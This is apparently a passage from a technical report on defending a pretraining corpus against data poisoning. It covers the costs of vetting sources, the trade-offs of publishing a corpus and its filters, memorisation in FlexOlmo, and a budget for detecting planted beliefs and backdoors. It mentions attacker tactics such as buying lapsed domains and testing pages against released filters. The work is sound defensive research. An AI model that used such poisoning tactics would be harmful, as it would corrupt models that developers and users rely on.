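Some evidence suggests that removing a data source mostly affects a model's performance on that source's subject. When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert from FlexOlmo, the model got worse at writing news but did about as well as before on unrelated tasks. They removed the expert from a finished model, so the result is only indirect evidence of what would happen if news or forums were left out of a corpus from the start.

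### Vetting additional sources

Each new source costs money to vet, even if its text is free. If a reviewer spends 30 minutes finding out who owns a website and reading a few pages, vetting costs about $23 per source at the average US rate, or about $23,000 for 1,000 sources. Limiting each source to 250 documents in a corpus of 100 million would require 400,000 sources, which would cost $9.4 million to vet.

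In the earlier example, 1,000 sources had a 63% chance of including at least one attacker. Vetting that catches half the attackers would lower this to 39%. Discarding half the sources at random would do the same without vetting, but the developer would lose half the independent text that might contradict a planted belief. Vetting is worth the money when those sources cover subjects missing from the rest of the corpus.

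### Publishing the corpus

Publishing a corpus lets outsiders find problems that its makers missed. The audit that found suspected child abuse images in LAION-5B was possible because LAION had published its image list and safety scores. Graf and colleagues could estimate how many planted comments reach Dolma 3 because its developers had released the filtering software.

Attackers can also use a published list of web addresses to find lapsed domains worth buying, and released filters to test a text before posting it. Such testing helped little with the planted comments described earlier, but an attacker who writes the whole page has much more control over its filter score.

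Keeping the filters secret gives limited protection, because an attacker can practise on similar public ones. A developer can publish the documents, their origins and their hashes while withholding the details of filters for specific attacks. Alternatively, it can give independent auditors full access under a confidentiality agreement, which hides the filters from attackers but requires the public to trust the auditors.

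FlexOlmo leaves data with its owners because some of them can't publish it, but this doesn't guarantee secrecy. Shi and colleagues gave the model the first 32 tokens of documents from its mathematics data and let it try ten times to continue each one. It closely reproduced 0.7% of them, compared with 0.1% for a model that had never trained on that data. The researchers advise owners of sensitive text to use a training method with formal privacy guarantees.

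### A budget for 100 million documents

Suppose a developer has $100,000 to protect a 7-billion-parameter model trained on this corpus. Based on FlexOlmo, one training run on 140 billion tokens takes about 5,160 GPU-hours and costs $12,100 at $2.35 per GPU-hour. The table's hours for engineers and auditors are rough guesses, priced at Mercor's rate of $86 per hour. Other staff cost $46.89 per hour.

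| Purchase | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Source records, hashes and deduplication | 300 hours of engineering | $25,800 |
| Vetting the largest and newest sources, and grouping them by operator | 500 sources, 30 minutes each | $11,700 |
| Quality classifier and a pass by GPT-6 Luna | Lower rate, with a short instruction and verdict | $8,200 |
| Reading one document from each large group of flagged ones | 2,005 documents, one minute each | $1,600 |
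| Reading a sample from new sources | 12,000 documents, one minute each | $9,400 |
| Comparison model trained without the new sources | 5,160 GPU-hours | $12,100 |
| Behavioural audit and trigger scan | 150 hours of auditing | $12,900 |
| Reserve | Remainder | $18,300 |

The reserve is enough to retrain the model once if the checks find a problem. At Amazon's $5.97 per GPU-hour, a training run would cost $30,800, and the comparison model alone would use up the reserve.

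To protect general quality, the developer should pay for deduplication and the classifier first. The developer should also cap large sources, since the failure of a few could damage the whole model. Ordinary benchmarks will reveal most of the remaining problems, and dilution usually weakens the rest.

The first defenses against planted beliefs are vetting sources and grouping them by operator, because these steps show whether 50 sites that agree have one owner. The next is a comparison model, which the developer can test alongside the main model before post-training, when a bias may take only a few hundred prompts to detect. The tests don't cover subjects that nobody thought to ask about, especially obscure ones with little independent coverage.

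For backdoors, the pass by Luna is the best first purchase, followed by the grouped review and the sample from new sources. The trigger scan gives a second chance to catch a backdoor that shows no obvious sign in the text. Splitting the pretraining data among 20 voting models would be a poor use of this corpus because each model would get seven billion tokens, enough for only about 350 million parameters by the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter. Voting or distillation makes more sense for fine-tuning data from several vendors.

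A substantial risk of a backdoor would remain even if every check came back clean. Suppose the chance of a backdoor was 5% before any checks, and the checks cover half the kinds that attackers might use and find 90% of the backdoors of those kinds. After clean results, the chance is still 2.8%. Finding every backdoor of the covered kinds would lower it only to 2.6%, but covering three-quarters of the kinds, still with a 90% detection rate, would lower it to 1.7%. Extra money is therefore better spent on a different type of test than on repeating the same one. Restricting what the model can do as an agent also helps, because it limits the damage from backdoors that no test can find.
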